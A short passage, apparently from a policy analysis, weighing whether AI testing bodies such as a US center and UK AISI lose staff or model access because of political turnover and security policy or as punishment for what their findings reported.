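The table gives too much weight to the content of findings if AI testing bodies keep losing staff and directors after elections or quarrels among officials, regardless of what they have just reported. The center's history up to November 2026 looks more like this than like punishment for results.

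For UK AISI, the most useful evidence would be how American companies treat other foreign testers. If they withhold new models from every foreign government, including those that have published nothing unwelcome, security policy is the likely reason for the September decision, but the incident report becomes a more plausible cause if they refuse only the British.
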